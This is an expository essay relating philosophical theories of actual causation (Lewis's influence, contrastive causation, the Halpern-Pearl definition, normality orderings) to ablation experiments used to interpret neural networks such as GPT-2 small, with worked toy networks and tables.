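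Lewis designed the theory for cases where a backup would have produced the effect anyway. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Small changes to Suzy's throw change how the bottle shatters, while the same changes to Billy's make almost no difference, so on this theory Suzy's throw is the cause.

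The corresponding experiment on a network is to replace an activation with each of a range of values and plot the output. In the threshold network, a sweep from 0 to 4 shows the jump at 2, which the small changes did not show. In the earlier network, where the output is (a − 2)² and a is always 1 or 3, the output falls from 4 to 0 and rises back to 4 over the same sweep.

Whether the component influences the output depends on which values are "not too distant". If only 1 and 3 count, because natural inputs produce no others, the output never varies and the component has no influence. It does have influence if every number between 0 and 4 counts. Lewis deliberately left the limit vague because he thought the ordinary idea of causation was vague on the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the difficulty this creates. If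 Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first and changed the shattering, so Lewis has to treat that alteration as too distant. But similar alterations of Suzy's throw seem to be among those that make her the cause. Lewis's account needs a measure of distance that separates these alterations, which he didn't supply.

### The button and the switchboard

Schaffer argues in *Causation, influence, and effluence* (2001) that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one example, Pam is in a room with a single button, Bob is in a room with a vast switchboard, and Vic is strapped to a chair and covered with electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and Vic gets an electric shock.

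Pam obviously caused the shock, but Schaffer adds details that leave her with almost no influence over it. It makes no difference how hard she presses or with which finger. Her button only started working at the moment she pressed it, and Bob would have delivered the same shock himself if she had pressed any earlier or been a millisecond late. Bob could also have changed the shock in countless ways. So Lewis's theory seems to make Bob's watching a cause and Pam's pressing at most a negligible one.

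Noordhof (2001), in *In defence of influence?*, replies that Schaffer has overlooked a chain of influence from Pam to the shock. Pam's pressing influenced what Bob saw and therefore whether he acted, and Bob's watching influences the shock if Schaffer is right. Noordhof also denies that operating a switchboard is an alteration of watching. Watching with one eye or through binoculars would be one, but neither would have affected Vic.

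Noordhof doesn't think this saves the theory entirely. In a revised version of the story, Bob's switches don't work if Pam presses at the right moment. She does, so Bob can't affect the shock. But he could have changed it if he had been watching at a slightly different time, in front of a working switch. To avoid counting Bob's watching as a cause, Lewis would have to treat a small difference in timing as too distant, while allowing larger alterations to Pam's situation. Noordhof doubts that any measure of similarity between alterations will do both.

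The chain also depends on the backup having a last chance to intervene. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, agrees that Lewis can handle Pam's case, because once Bob has checked the signal in the wire and decided to do nothing, the rest of the signal can still make a difference. But Jovanović thinks the theory fails for an example that Ned Hall credits to Stephen Yablo. Suzy throws an ordinary rock at a bottle, while Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and its own propulsion. The Smart Rock tracks Suzy's rock, and if her rock deviated even slightly, it would make the bottle shatter at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way. Because the tracking continues until the bottle breaks, no intermediate event influences the shattering.

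Networks can have components in Pam's position, because other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one. Sweeping over the first component's values may then change the output little, even though that component caused it. The Smart Rock is less of a worry, because a forward pass runs through a fixed series of layers. After the last layer that could compensate, a researcher can still alter what the first component contributed to the residual stream and see whether the output changes.

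Bob's position is a particular problem for sweeps. Suppose a head outputs zero on the current sentence. Setting it to a series of large values may change the prediction dramatically, even though the head added nothing on this sentence. The sweep measures what the head could do to the output, which is useful for controlling the network, but explaining this prediction also requires knowing what the head contributed. Schaffer draws a similar conclusion and proposes that a theory of causation needs some notion of a process running from the cause to the effect, as the current runs from Pam's button to Vic.

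Influence is also hard to turn into a single number. Lewis says it comes in degrees and depends on several things, including how many alterations matter and how much the resulting effects differ. Goh (2020) tests this with an example from Michael Strevens, in which Sylvie and Bruno shoot identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno's is on course to hit it directly. The balls collide and swap paths, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar. If she had aimed or timed her shot differently, there would have been no collision, and Bruno's ball would have broken the jar in the same way.

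Sungho Choi found chains of influence from Sylvie's shot to the jar, for example through her ball's mass just before the collision. Goh accepts those chains for the sake of argument. But fewer kinds of alteration make a difference along them than for Bruno's shot, so Lewis's theory would probably rank Sylvie as much less of a cause than Bruno, whereas Goh thinks she is at least as much a cause. Researchers who summarise a sweep as one score face a similar problem, since the score depends on which values they include and how they weight them.

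### Stating the alternative

Another approach, known as contrastive causation, makes the alternative part of the causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three versions. One specifies an alternative to the effect, another specifies an alternative to the cause, and the third, which Schaffer defended in 2005, specifies both. In Schaffer's version, a complete causal claim has the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*".

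On this view, the question of whether hemlock caused Socrates' death has no answer until somebody specifies the contrasts. Drinking hemlock rather than wine caused him to die rather than survive. Drinking hemlock rather than jumping from a tower did not, and neither did drinking that much hemlock rather than a drop less. All three statements are true. The near copy that troubled Lewis is one possible contrast, and usually an uninteresting one.

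Contrasts also explain the purple flame example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cei Maslen points out that adding the salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the curtains caught fire because there was a purple flame rather than no flame. The two claims don't form a chain, because the alternative in the first is a yellow flame and the alternative in the second is no flame.

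Counterfactual ablation makes a contrast of this kind. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John, but replaces one head's activation with its value on the same sentence about Alice and Tom. If the model then favours "Tom", the researcher can report that the original activation, rather than the one from the other sentence, caused the model to favour "John" rather than "Tom". All four parts of that claim, the two activations and the two names, come from the experiment.

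Other ablations fit the same form. Zero ablation contrasts the actual activation with zero, and mean ablation contrasts it with the average. A paper that reports only that a head "matters" omits the contrast, which is part of its causal claim. In *Contrastive causation in the law*, Schaffer argues that stating contrasts can help lawyers ask causal questions more explicitly. Stating them could help researchers who report ablations in the same way.

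Resampling is harder to fit, because it uses a set of alternatives. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, allows for sets, in claims of the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". But he concludes that causation is well defined only if either all or none of the members of C* are suitably related to members of E*. Suppose that in the threshold network, where a is 3, other inputs produce activations of 1 and 4. Replacing 3 with 1 changes the output, and replacing it with 4 does not. By Northcott's standard, there is no definite answer to whether 3 "rather than the other values" caused the output. Resample ablation still gives an answer, the average change, but averaging hides the fact that only one of the alternatives changes the output.

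Stating a contrast doesn't show that it is the right one. McDonnell argues that Schaffer's approach only moves the original problem, since somebody still has to decide which alternative is relevant. Structural causal models have the same problem, because somebody has to decide which values a variable can take. If a model allows Socrates to drink only hemlock or arsenic, he dies either way, so drinking the hemlock makes no difference to whether he dies. A neural network has no such limit, because a researcher can set an activation to any number.

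In counterfactual ablation, the replacement value comes from a second input, but the researcher chooses that input. Suppose a head detects that a word is a name, but not which name it is. Its activation will be the same for "John" and "Tom", so replacing one activation with the other will have no effect. If the researcher instead takes the activation from a sentence with no name in that position, the same head may turn out to be essential.

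## Formal definitions of actual causation applied to networks

A structural causal model evaluates "if X were x′" by replacing X's equation with X = x′ and solving the remaining equations. In a network, solving the equations in order is a forward pass. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, compare the equals signs to assignment statements in a computer program, because setting the variable on the left-hand side to a new value doesn't change the variables on the right.

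The procedure needs a definite value, which "if the activation were not 3" doesn't supply.

### Equations and closest worlds

Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, related this procedure to the theory of closest worlds. For any causal model without feedback, he builds a matching set of possible worlds, each of which assigns a value to every variable. The closest world where X is x′ is the one the procedure produces.

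Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a forest, lightning strikes, and the forest burns. In the closest world without the match, lightning still strikes. The forest still burns in that world if either was enough to start the fire, but not if the fire needed both. Structural equations and the ordering of worlds by closeness give the same answer for every intervention of this kind. This also holds for ablations in a neural network, because a forward pass has no feedback.

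But the agreement holds only for suppositions that give a definite value to each variable they change. The equations determine the closest world where an activation is 1 and the closest world where it is 0, but not which of the two is closer to the actual world. Halpern points out that many different orderings fit the same equations. A researcher therefore can't determine from a network's weights which alternative to 3 is the closest.

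### What "not x" could mean

"X is not x" means that X has one of its other values, so it is a disjunction. In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther notes that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl left disjunctions out of the "if" clause when they defined causation for causal models. Halpern and Pearl considered allowing disjunctive causes, but thought that none would remain once all the relevant facts were known. Günther agrees with the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, who argues that such causes exist, and extends the semantics to cover them.

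There are several ways to decide whether "if X were not x, then C" is true. For causal models, *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) counts it as true when at least one other value of X would bring about C. On the closest-world theory, C has to hold in the closest worlds where X has another value. The two rules agree when X has only two possible values, but can disagree when it has more. Suppose Y copies X, and X is 0 but could have been 1 or 2. On the first rule, "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are both true. No ordering of worlds makes both true on the closest-world theory, because Y can't be 1 and 2 in the same world.

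A stricter rule requires C to follow from every disjunct. Halpern and Pass find this rule in a logic by Rachael Briggs, who concedes that most authors reject it. Each rule suggests a different experiment on a network. A researcher could look for any value that changes the output, test the one value that seems closest, or check that every alternative value changes the output. Resample ablation does none of these, because it averages over the alternatives.

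### Resampling and imaging

Imaging, David Lewis's rule for revising probabilities, is the closest counterpart to that average in the theory of counterfactuals. When a supposition rules out a world, imaging moves that world's probability to the closest worlds where the supposition is true. Ordinary conditioning instead spreads the probability over all the remaining worlds in proportion to their probabilities.

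Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, adds two provisions. Worlds with the same past are equally close, and worlds that tie for closest receive shares in proportion to their prior probabilities. Under these provisions, imaging on X = x gives exactly the same probabilities as an intervention that sets X to x. Imaging also gives an answer where the intervention is undefined, as in "X is x₂ or x₃". If z stands for the past, meaning everything that X doesn't affect, the probability of an outcome y is

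P(y) = Σ_z P(z) · [P(y | x₂, z) P(x₂ | z) + P(y | x₃, z) P(x₃ | z)] / [P(x₂ | z) + P(x₃ | z)]

Pearl interprets this formula as a stochastic policy. An agent observes z and then sets X to x₂ or x₃ at random, with odds of P(x₂ | z) to P(x₃ | z).

Resample ablation is also a stochastic policy, because it sets an activation to a random value with fixed odds. But Pearl doesn't discuss neural networks, and his formula is undefined if we apply it directly to one, because an activation's past includes the network's input, which determines the activation. Given the input, every value except the actual one has probability zero, so the odds among those other values are 0 to 0.

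The formula works again if we leave the input out of the past. Each alternative is then weighted in proportion to how often it occurs across all inputs. Resample ablation differs only in that it sometimes draws the actual value again. If a share p of inputs produce the actual value, the average change under resampling is 1 − p times the average change under imaging. Suppose an activation is 1 or 3 equally often, and the network outputs it unchanged. Starting from 3, imaging lowers the output by 2, while resampling lowers it by 1 on average. The difference is negligible when hardly any two inputs produce the same activation.

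Leaving out the past can change the answer a great deal, as Pearl shows with a story about taxis. A diner has had a terrible meal and wishes the driver had gone to either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of customers to the first restaurant, where the diner ate, and 10% to each of the others. On those figures alone, the second and third restaurants are equally likely alternatives. But suppose a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant, while the rest choose the first eight times out of nine and otherwise the second. If the first restaurant were ruled out and drivers kept to these habits, 90% of customers would go to the second and 10% to the third. This diner's driver went to the first, so must be one of the majority and would certainly have chosen the second.

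A researcher who resamples an activation faces the same choice. Replacements can come from all inputs or only from inputs of the same kind, such as other questions if the original input is a question, and the two may give very different odds. Pearl's link between imaging and stochastic policies therefore supports treating resample ablation as one way to spread "not x" over the alternatives to x, but it doesn't favor the weights that resampling uses over others.

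Pearl ends with an imagined debate between two analysts. One accepts the default weights when nothing better is known. The other calls them "utterly ad hoc" and would report only the interval from the lowest to the highest result of the separate actions. If the alternatives to a = 3 are 0, 1 and 2, and the output is (a − 2)², the results are 4, 1 and 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 4.

### Halpern's definition

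A definite counterfactual about one component still doesn't settle whether the component caused the output, because another component may have been ready to take over. Halpern and Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Let X be a variable, or a set of variables, with the actual value x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an event E if it meets three conditions:

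- **AC1.** X = x and E both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is an alternative value x′, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that E would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 tests whether the effect depends on the cause. If W is empty, AC2 is the "but for" test used in law, which is also the test an ordinary ablation performs. If W contains other variables, holding them fixed creates a contingency, a setting that may reveal a hidden dependence.

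A small example network has the input x = 1, a main component P = x, and a backup B = max(0, x − P). The output is P + B, and the effect to explain is that the output is at least 1.

| Run | P | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P set to 0, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating P changes nothing, because the backup, B, compensates. But B contributed nothing in the actual run. If the researcher holds B at 0 while setting P to 0, the effect disappears, so P = 1 is an actual cause. Researchers can easily run this experiment on a real network by recording B's activation in the normal run and writing it back in during the ablation.

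The last row breaks the network's equations twice, by setting P to 0 and by holding B at 0 when B's formula would have made it 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock calls such suppositions "explicitly nonforetracking" because they block a consequence that would normally follow. No natural input produces x = 1, P = 0 and B = 0 together, so the test that reveals P's role also takes the network off-distribution.

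### Rocks and antidotes

The definition handles the example of Suzy's and Billy's rocks in the same way. Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's hasn't already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Suzy's throw fails the "but for" test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because no set of facts that we could hold fixed would make the shattering depend on it.

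This verdict depends on having separate variables for throwing and hitting. With only the two throws and the shattering, the equations would be the same for both children. Similarly, P counts as a cause only if the researcher represents B as a separate component. Otherwise, the output is max(P, x), which is still 1 when P is 0. There is then nothing to hold fixed, so P is not a cause, even though the network computes the same function.

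The verdict also depends on holding the background conditions fixed. Halpern and Pass describe an ordering of worlds in which the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where neither child throws. In that world the bottle survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. In a network, holding the input fixed rules out this kind of backtracking.

Hitchcock gives a harder case for the definition. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, Victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable, because the antidote only neutralised a threat that it had provoked.

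The story has the same equations as the small network if P = 1 means that the coffee contains the antidote and B = 1 means that it contains no poison. Victim survives if either is 1, and B is 1 only when P is 0. So P may resemble Suzy's throw, which people readily call a cause, or the antidote, which they don't, and the equations don't determine which. Halpern and Hitchcock respond by adding a normality ordering, which ranks worlds by how typical or proper they are and can exclude the strange world where Assassin adds poison without the antidote.

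### Two sufficient causes

In preemption, as in the case of the two rocks, one process cuts off another. In symmetric overdetermination, both processes run to completion and either alone would have been enough. Suppose the components P and Q each copy the input x = 1, and the output is P + Q. The output is at least 1 if either component is active. Setting P to 0 therefore leaves the output at least 1, whether or not we hold Q at its actual value of 1.

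Under the modified definition, the pair of components is the cause, and each component is only part of it. The original definition counts each component as a full cause because it allows contingencies that didn't occur. If Q had been 0, the effect would have depended on P. Allowing such contingencies would also make Billy's throw a cause, so the original definition adds a condition to rule this out. The effect must still occur when X keeps its actual value in the contingency, even if other variables return to their actual values.

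Some odd causes still satisfy that condition. Halpern discusses an example from Brad Weslake in which a lamp lights when at least two of three switches are in the same position. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. Switch A is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on and A plays no part in lighting it. But if one of the other switches had been at 1, the lamp would have depended on A. A is therefore a cause under the original definition, though not under the modified one.

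Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the older versions, and that every ordinary "but for" cause is a cause under all of them. So if ablating one component removes the effect, that component is a cause whichever version we use. If ablating it leaves the effect in place, the researcher still has to try contingencies, meaning different settings of the other components, and larger groups of components. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgements about symmetric overdetermination, so he wouldn't use such cases to test a theory.

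### The boulder and the hiker

Ned Hall devised an example that challenges the idea that causation is transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and walks on unharmed. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to keep walking, yet it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking.

The boulder case is harder to resolve than the purple flame case, because the hiker's ducking is both effect and cause, whereas those roles belonged to different aspects of the flame. Lewis defined causation as a chain, so he had to accept that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. He thought people resist this conclusion because boulders generally stop hikers, which is irrelevant to what this boulder did.

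Halpern's definition doesn't need chains, and it gives the more natural verdict that the boulder isn't a cause of the hiker's continuing to walk. Without the boulder the hiker would have kept walking, even with the ducking held fixed, since ducking is harmless when there is no boulder. A network can have the same structure. Suppose components A and C can only be 0 or 1, A is 1, C copies A, and the output is 1 − (A − C), which is 1. Then A is a cause of C's value, and C is a cause of the output being at least 1, because setting C alone to 0 lowers the output to 0. But A isn't a cause of the output being at least 1, because setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, or raises it to 2 if C is held at 1.

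This result depends on the restriction to 0 and 1. If A could be 5 while C stayed at 1, the output would be −3, and A would be a cause.

### Which values count

AC2 requires only that some alternative value would remove the effect. In the toy network with output (a − 2)², the activation a is 3, so the output is 1. Whether a = 3 caused that output depends on which values a is allowed to take and on how we describe the effect.

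| Values allowed for a | Cause of "the output is 1"? | Cause of "the output is at least 1"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | No | No |
| 0 and 3 | Yes | No |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Every number from 0 to 4 | Yes | Yes |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling each test particular values of x′. A success with any allowed value establishes that the component is a cause, but a failure rules out only the value tested, in the contingency where it was tested. The definition therefore doesn't determine which ablation method is correct, and it becomes very permissive if every real number is allowed. In the network with the backup, B's formula never produces a negative number, but setting B to −1 makes the output fall to 0. If that value is allowed, the idle backup counts as a cause of the output being at least 1.

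Halpern and Pass give the example of a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. Bob runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, running away caused the explosion, because Bob could have entered the right code instead. This seems unfair if Bob didn't know the code. Searching a network's activation space for some vector that changes the output can make a component count as a cause on equally weak grounds, since the space is vast and the component might never produce the vector that works.

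Using the closest alternative avoids this, because Bob would probably have entered a wrong code. But Halpern and Pass think that with a one-digit code the "some value" rule arguably gives the better answer. They also show how to get back from one rule to the other, by letting the contingency (the facts held fixed) include statements such as "a is either 3 or 1". This statement is true in the actual run, and supposing that a is not 3 then leaves only 1, so choosing the contingency in effect also chooses the value to contrast with 3.

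The values allowed for one component can change whether another counts as part of a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the modified definition, if Julie could have given him nothing, her dose is a cause by itself and Jane's isn't part of any cause. If Julie's only other option was half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both doses had been smaller, so Jane's dose becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on Julie's options.

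The older versions have a similar weakness. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under those versions, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kg, but not if the larger one could only have dumped 0 or 100 kg. Similarly, whether one attention head in a network counts as a cause may depend on whether the researcher allows another head to take the value zero.

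### Rival accounts

Hitchcock proposed a different test in 2001, which follows individual routes from cause to effect. X causes Z if there is a route between them along which Z depends on X when the variables on all the other routes keep their actual values. This test counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but Halpern gives a case where it fails. A component A has the value 1 and feeds two others, B and C, which copy it. The output is 1 if either B or C is 1. Setting A to 0 changes the output to 0, so A is a cause. But when we test the route through B, we hold C at 1, so the output stays at 1. The route through C fails for the same reason. A researcher who tests a head's outgoing paths one at a time could likewise wrongly conclude that the head isn't a cause.

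Another approach weights each alternative value by its probability. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) attributes this approach to Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens's 2015 account. Under it, the fact that one code in 10¹⁰⁰ defuses the bomb would matter little. The approach still needs a source for the probabilities, and the taxi story shows how much they can depend on what we hold fixed.

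### Computing causes for a network's predictions

Even with the allowed values settled, the number of possible contingencies is enormous. A researcher testing one attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small could hold any combination of the 132 heads in later layers fixed, which gives 2¹³², or about 5 × 10³⁹, possibilities. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

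Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, found a way to search many contingencies at once. They explain predictions in terms of input features that are all either true or false, and they assume a causal model of how those features affect one another. In their running example, a network predicts whether a loan applicant will default from five features, including high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. The score is 0.66, and anything from 0.5 upwards counts as high risk. The algorithm flips a candidate cause and leaves open which of the other features keep their actual values and which respond to the change. It then calculates upper and lower bounds on the score across all those possibilities:

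1. If the score is at least 0.5 throughout, the algorithm discards the whole group of contingencies.
2. If the score is below 0.5 throughout, the candidate satisfies AC2.
3. If the bounds include both outcomes, the algorithm settles one more feature's role and examines the two smaller groups separately.

The algorithm tests small sets of features before large ones and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, so every cause it returns is minimal, as AC3 requires. Within 180 seconds per case, it found every minimal cause in models with up to 28 features, which have as many as 2.3 × 10¹³ possible pairs of candidate causes and contingencies. In 68.7% of cases there was more than one minimal cause, so a method that returned a single explanation would have missed the others.

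Strobel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to data from the US food assistance programme SNAP. Treating the features as independent more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious according to the causal model. That figure is only as reliable as the causal model, which the algorithm takes as given. The method also avoids having to choose a replacement value, because a true-or-false feature has only one alternative, whereas an internal activation has infinitely many.

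Urbaniak and colleagues deal with larger ranges by turning both of AC2's "there is" clauses into averages. To compute their score, probabilistic causal impact, they draw alternative values from one distribution and sets of candidate causes and fixed variables from another. They then estimate how often changing a candidate would change the outcome, and how often leaving it alone would preserve the outcome. In their example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender wouldn't help, since she would then fail the credit check, and changing only her credit wouldn't help, since the bank doesn't check women's credit. But if we hold fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, and her gender correctly scores higher than her credit.

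In a synthetic model with four types of causal structure, including preemption and overdetermination, the score agreed with the definition of actual causation in all ten comparisons. It also remained practical to compute on problems too large for an exact search. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. However, random sampling can miss a rare contingency, or averaging can hide it among many that show no effect.

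The score also depends on the distribution of alternative values, which the researcher has to choose. In the toy network, if the distribution contains only 1 and 3, changing a never changes the output. If 0 has a probability of one tenth, the output changes from 1 to 4 in a tenth of the draws, and a = 3 becomes a cause with a low score.

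## Normality, defaults and experiments on human judgement

One way to limit the alternatives is to count only those that are at least as normal as what actually happened. The idea draws on norm theory (Kahneman and Miller, 1986), which concerns the alternatives that an event brings to mind. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) builds on their observation that when people imagine that an event had not happened, they tend to change something exceptional in the events that led to it rather than something routine. Suppose somebody leaves work at 5.30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. People blame the traffic, even though leaving at 5.20 would also have got them home on time.

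### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern adds a ranking of worlds by normality to a structural causal model and calls the result an extended causal model. A world is a list of values for the model's variables, and it doesn't have to obey the model's equations. The definition of an actual cause stays the same, except that the world showing that the effect depends on the cause (the witness) must be at least as normal as the actual world.

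This condition stops the antidote from counting as a cause, because the witness is a strange world where Assassin adds poison even though there is no antidote. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause under the older Halpern–Pearl definition, because the witness can be an ordinary world where neither child throws.

The 2008 version ranks every world with a whole number, and higher numbers mean less normal worlds. Halpern's example gives 0 to coffee with nothing added, 1 to coffee with only poison or only antidote, and 2 to coffee with both. Suppose Assassin decides not to poison the coffee and Bodyguard adds the antidote anyway. The actual world (antidote only) and the witness (poison only) both have rank 1, and the rule accepts ties, so under these ranks the antidote would still count as a cause of Victim's survival, though hardly anybody would say it saved Victim.

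Halpern and Hitchcock later replaced the numbers with a partial ordering, in which some pairs of worlds can't be compared. Coffee with antidote but no poison and coffee with poison but no antidote depart from ordinary coffee in different ways, so neither is at least as normal as the other, and the witness fails. Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to grade causes. People should be more willing to call something a cause when its most normal witness is more normal than those of the other candidates.

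In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, a neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. The equation is D = H × (1 − W). The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them. Philosophers agree on these facts but disagree about whether the neighbour's omission caused the deaths. Halpern and Hitchcock represent four positions by changing only the normality ranking of the world where it is hot and the neighbour waters the flowers.

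| Position | Normality of the world with watering | Is the omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Below the actual world | No |
| Omissions are secondary causes | At least level with the actual world, but well below the cool-weather world | Yes, but less so than the heat |
| Omissions are full causes | Close to, or level with, the cool-weather world | Yes, about as much as the heat |
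| It depends on the neighbour's duties | At least level with the actual world only if the neighbour ought to have watered | Only in that case |

### What normality leaves alone

In every row of the table, the flowers would have lived if the neighbour had watered them. The equations determine which counterfactuals are true, and the ordering determines only which of them matter when people look for causes. Halpern and Hitchcock call this a "conceptual division of labor" and contrast it with the work of Peter Menzies and Franz Huber, where the ordering also affects which counterfactuals are true. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) reports that Huber even suggests deriving the causal structure itself from normality.

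For a neural network, normality is better used to decide which counterfactuals are relevant than which are true, because the weights already determine the output for every replacement value. In the toy network with output (a − 2)², the output would have been 4 if a had been 0, even if a is never 0 in practice. That statement would still be true if a normality ordering made the run irrelevant to an explanation.

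Someone still has to order the worlds by normality. Five true-or-false variables produce 32 worlds, which can be strictly ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid most of this work by assuming that variables normally obey their equations, so only the exceptions need to be listed.

Applied strictly, their shortcut would prevent any ablation from showing that an internal component was a cause, a consequence they don't discuss. An ablated run breaks an equation at the ablated component, so it would never count as at least as normal as the actual run. A researcher who wants to use a normality ordering therefore has to exempt the ablated component and judge the replacement value by how typical it is across inputs.

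### Objections to defaults

Norms differ between people and situations, so a definition of causation that includes them may seem to make causation subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account of actual causation is subjective, value-laden, dependent on context and vague. They reply that we should look for objectivity in the equations, which are objective once somebody has chosen suitable variables, rather than in judgements of actual causation, which assign responsibility after the fact. People also cannot choose norms at will. For example, a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the norms behind the argument.

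Others object that defaults are unnecessary. Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single one out. Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination" and had nothing to say about the principles behind it. On this view, the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of a fire as the match, but people don't bother to mention it.

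The title of Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017) indicates a similar opposition to defaults. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) lists Blanchard and Schaffer among researchers who think norms affect causal judgements by making some counterfactuals seem more relevant than others. If these researchers are right, norms could change what people say about causes without being part of causation.

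Halpern and Hitchcock think the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because both sides accept an objective structure of dependence and agree that context influences which causes people select. The two sides differ over whether "actual causation" belongs to the structure or to the selection. Halpern and Hitchcock assign it to the selection, partly because the equations can't distinguish cases like Suzy's throw and the antidote. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, treats selection as only one kind of causal judgement, so its sensitivity to social norms doesn't threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general.

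This dispute matters mainly when a researcher says that a component "caused" the output without stating the replacement value. A report that gives both the replacement value and the resulting output is true under any norms.

### The professor and the pens

Halpern and Hitchcock describe a story about a philosophy department that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser used in 2008 to test the influence of norms. The receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups usually take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message.

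Each participant rated one statement from −3 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). The average rating was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and −1.2 for the same statement about the assistant. Both actions were common and the problem depended equally on each, so the rule most likely explains the difference in ratings.

Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant did the same thing in both versions. People seem to judge a cause partly by comparing it with the other candidates, as we would expect from Halpern and Hitchcock's grading of causes.

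The story also shows why a single ordering may be too crude. The professor's action is common but forbidden, so it is normal in one sense and abnormal in another. Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, object that Halpern and Hitchcock combine the two senses in one ordering. They instead give the professor a 70% chance of taking a pen and record the rule as a separate, much lower probability that describes how professors ought to behave.

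### When abnormal causes get less credit

Icard and colleagues propose a formula for how strongly people will judge that C caused E. They suppose that people imagine alternatives, and that normal ones come to mind more often. When people imagine that C is absent, they ask whether E would have failed to happen, which tests whether C was necessary. When they imagine that C is present, they ask whether E would still have happened if other conditions had varied, which tests whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is

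(1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency,

where P(C) is the chance of imagining that C is present.

Suppose E needs both C and another factor A, and P(A) is 0.5. The necessity of C is then 1 and its sufficiency is 0.5. The strength of C is 0.95 if C is rare, with P(C) = 0.1, and 0.55 if it is common, with P(C) = 0.9. But if either factor is enough for E and both are present, the necessity of C is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. Its strength is then P(C), so a common cause should get more credit than a rare one.

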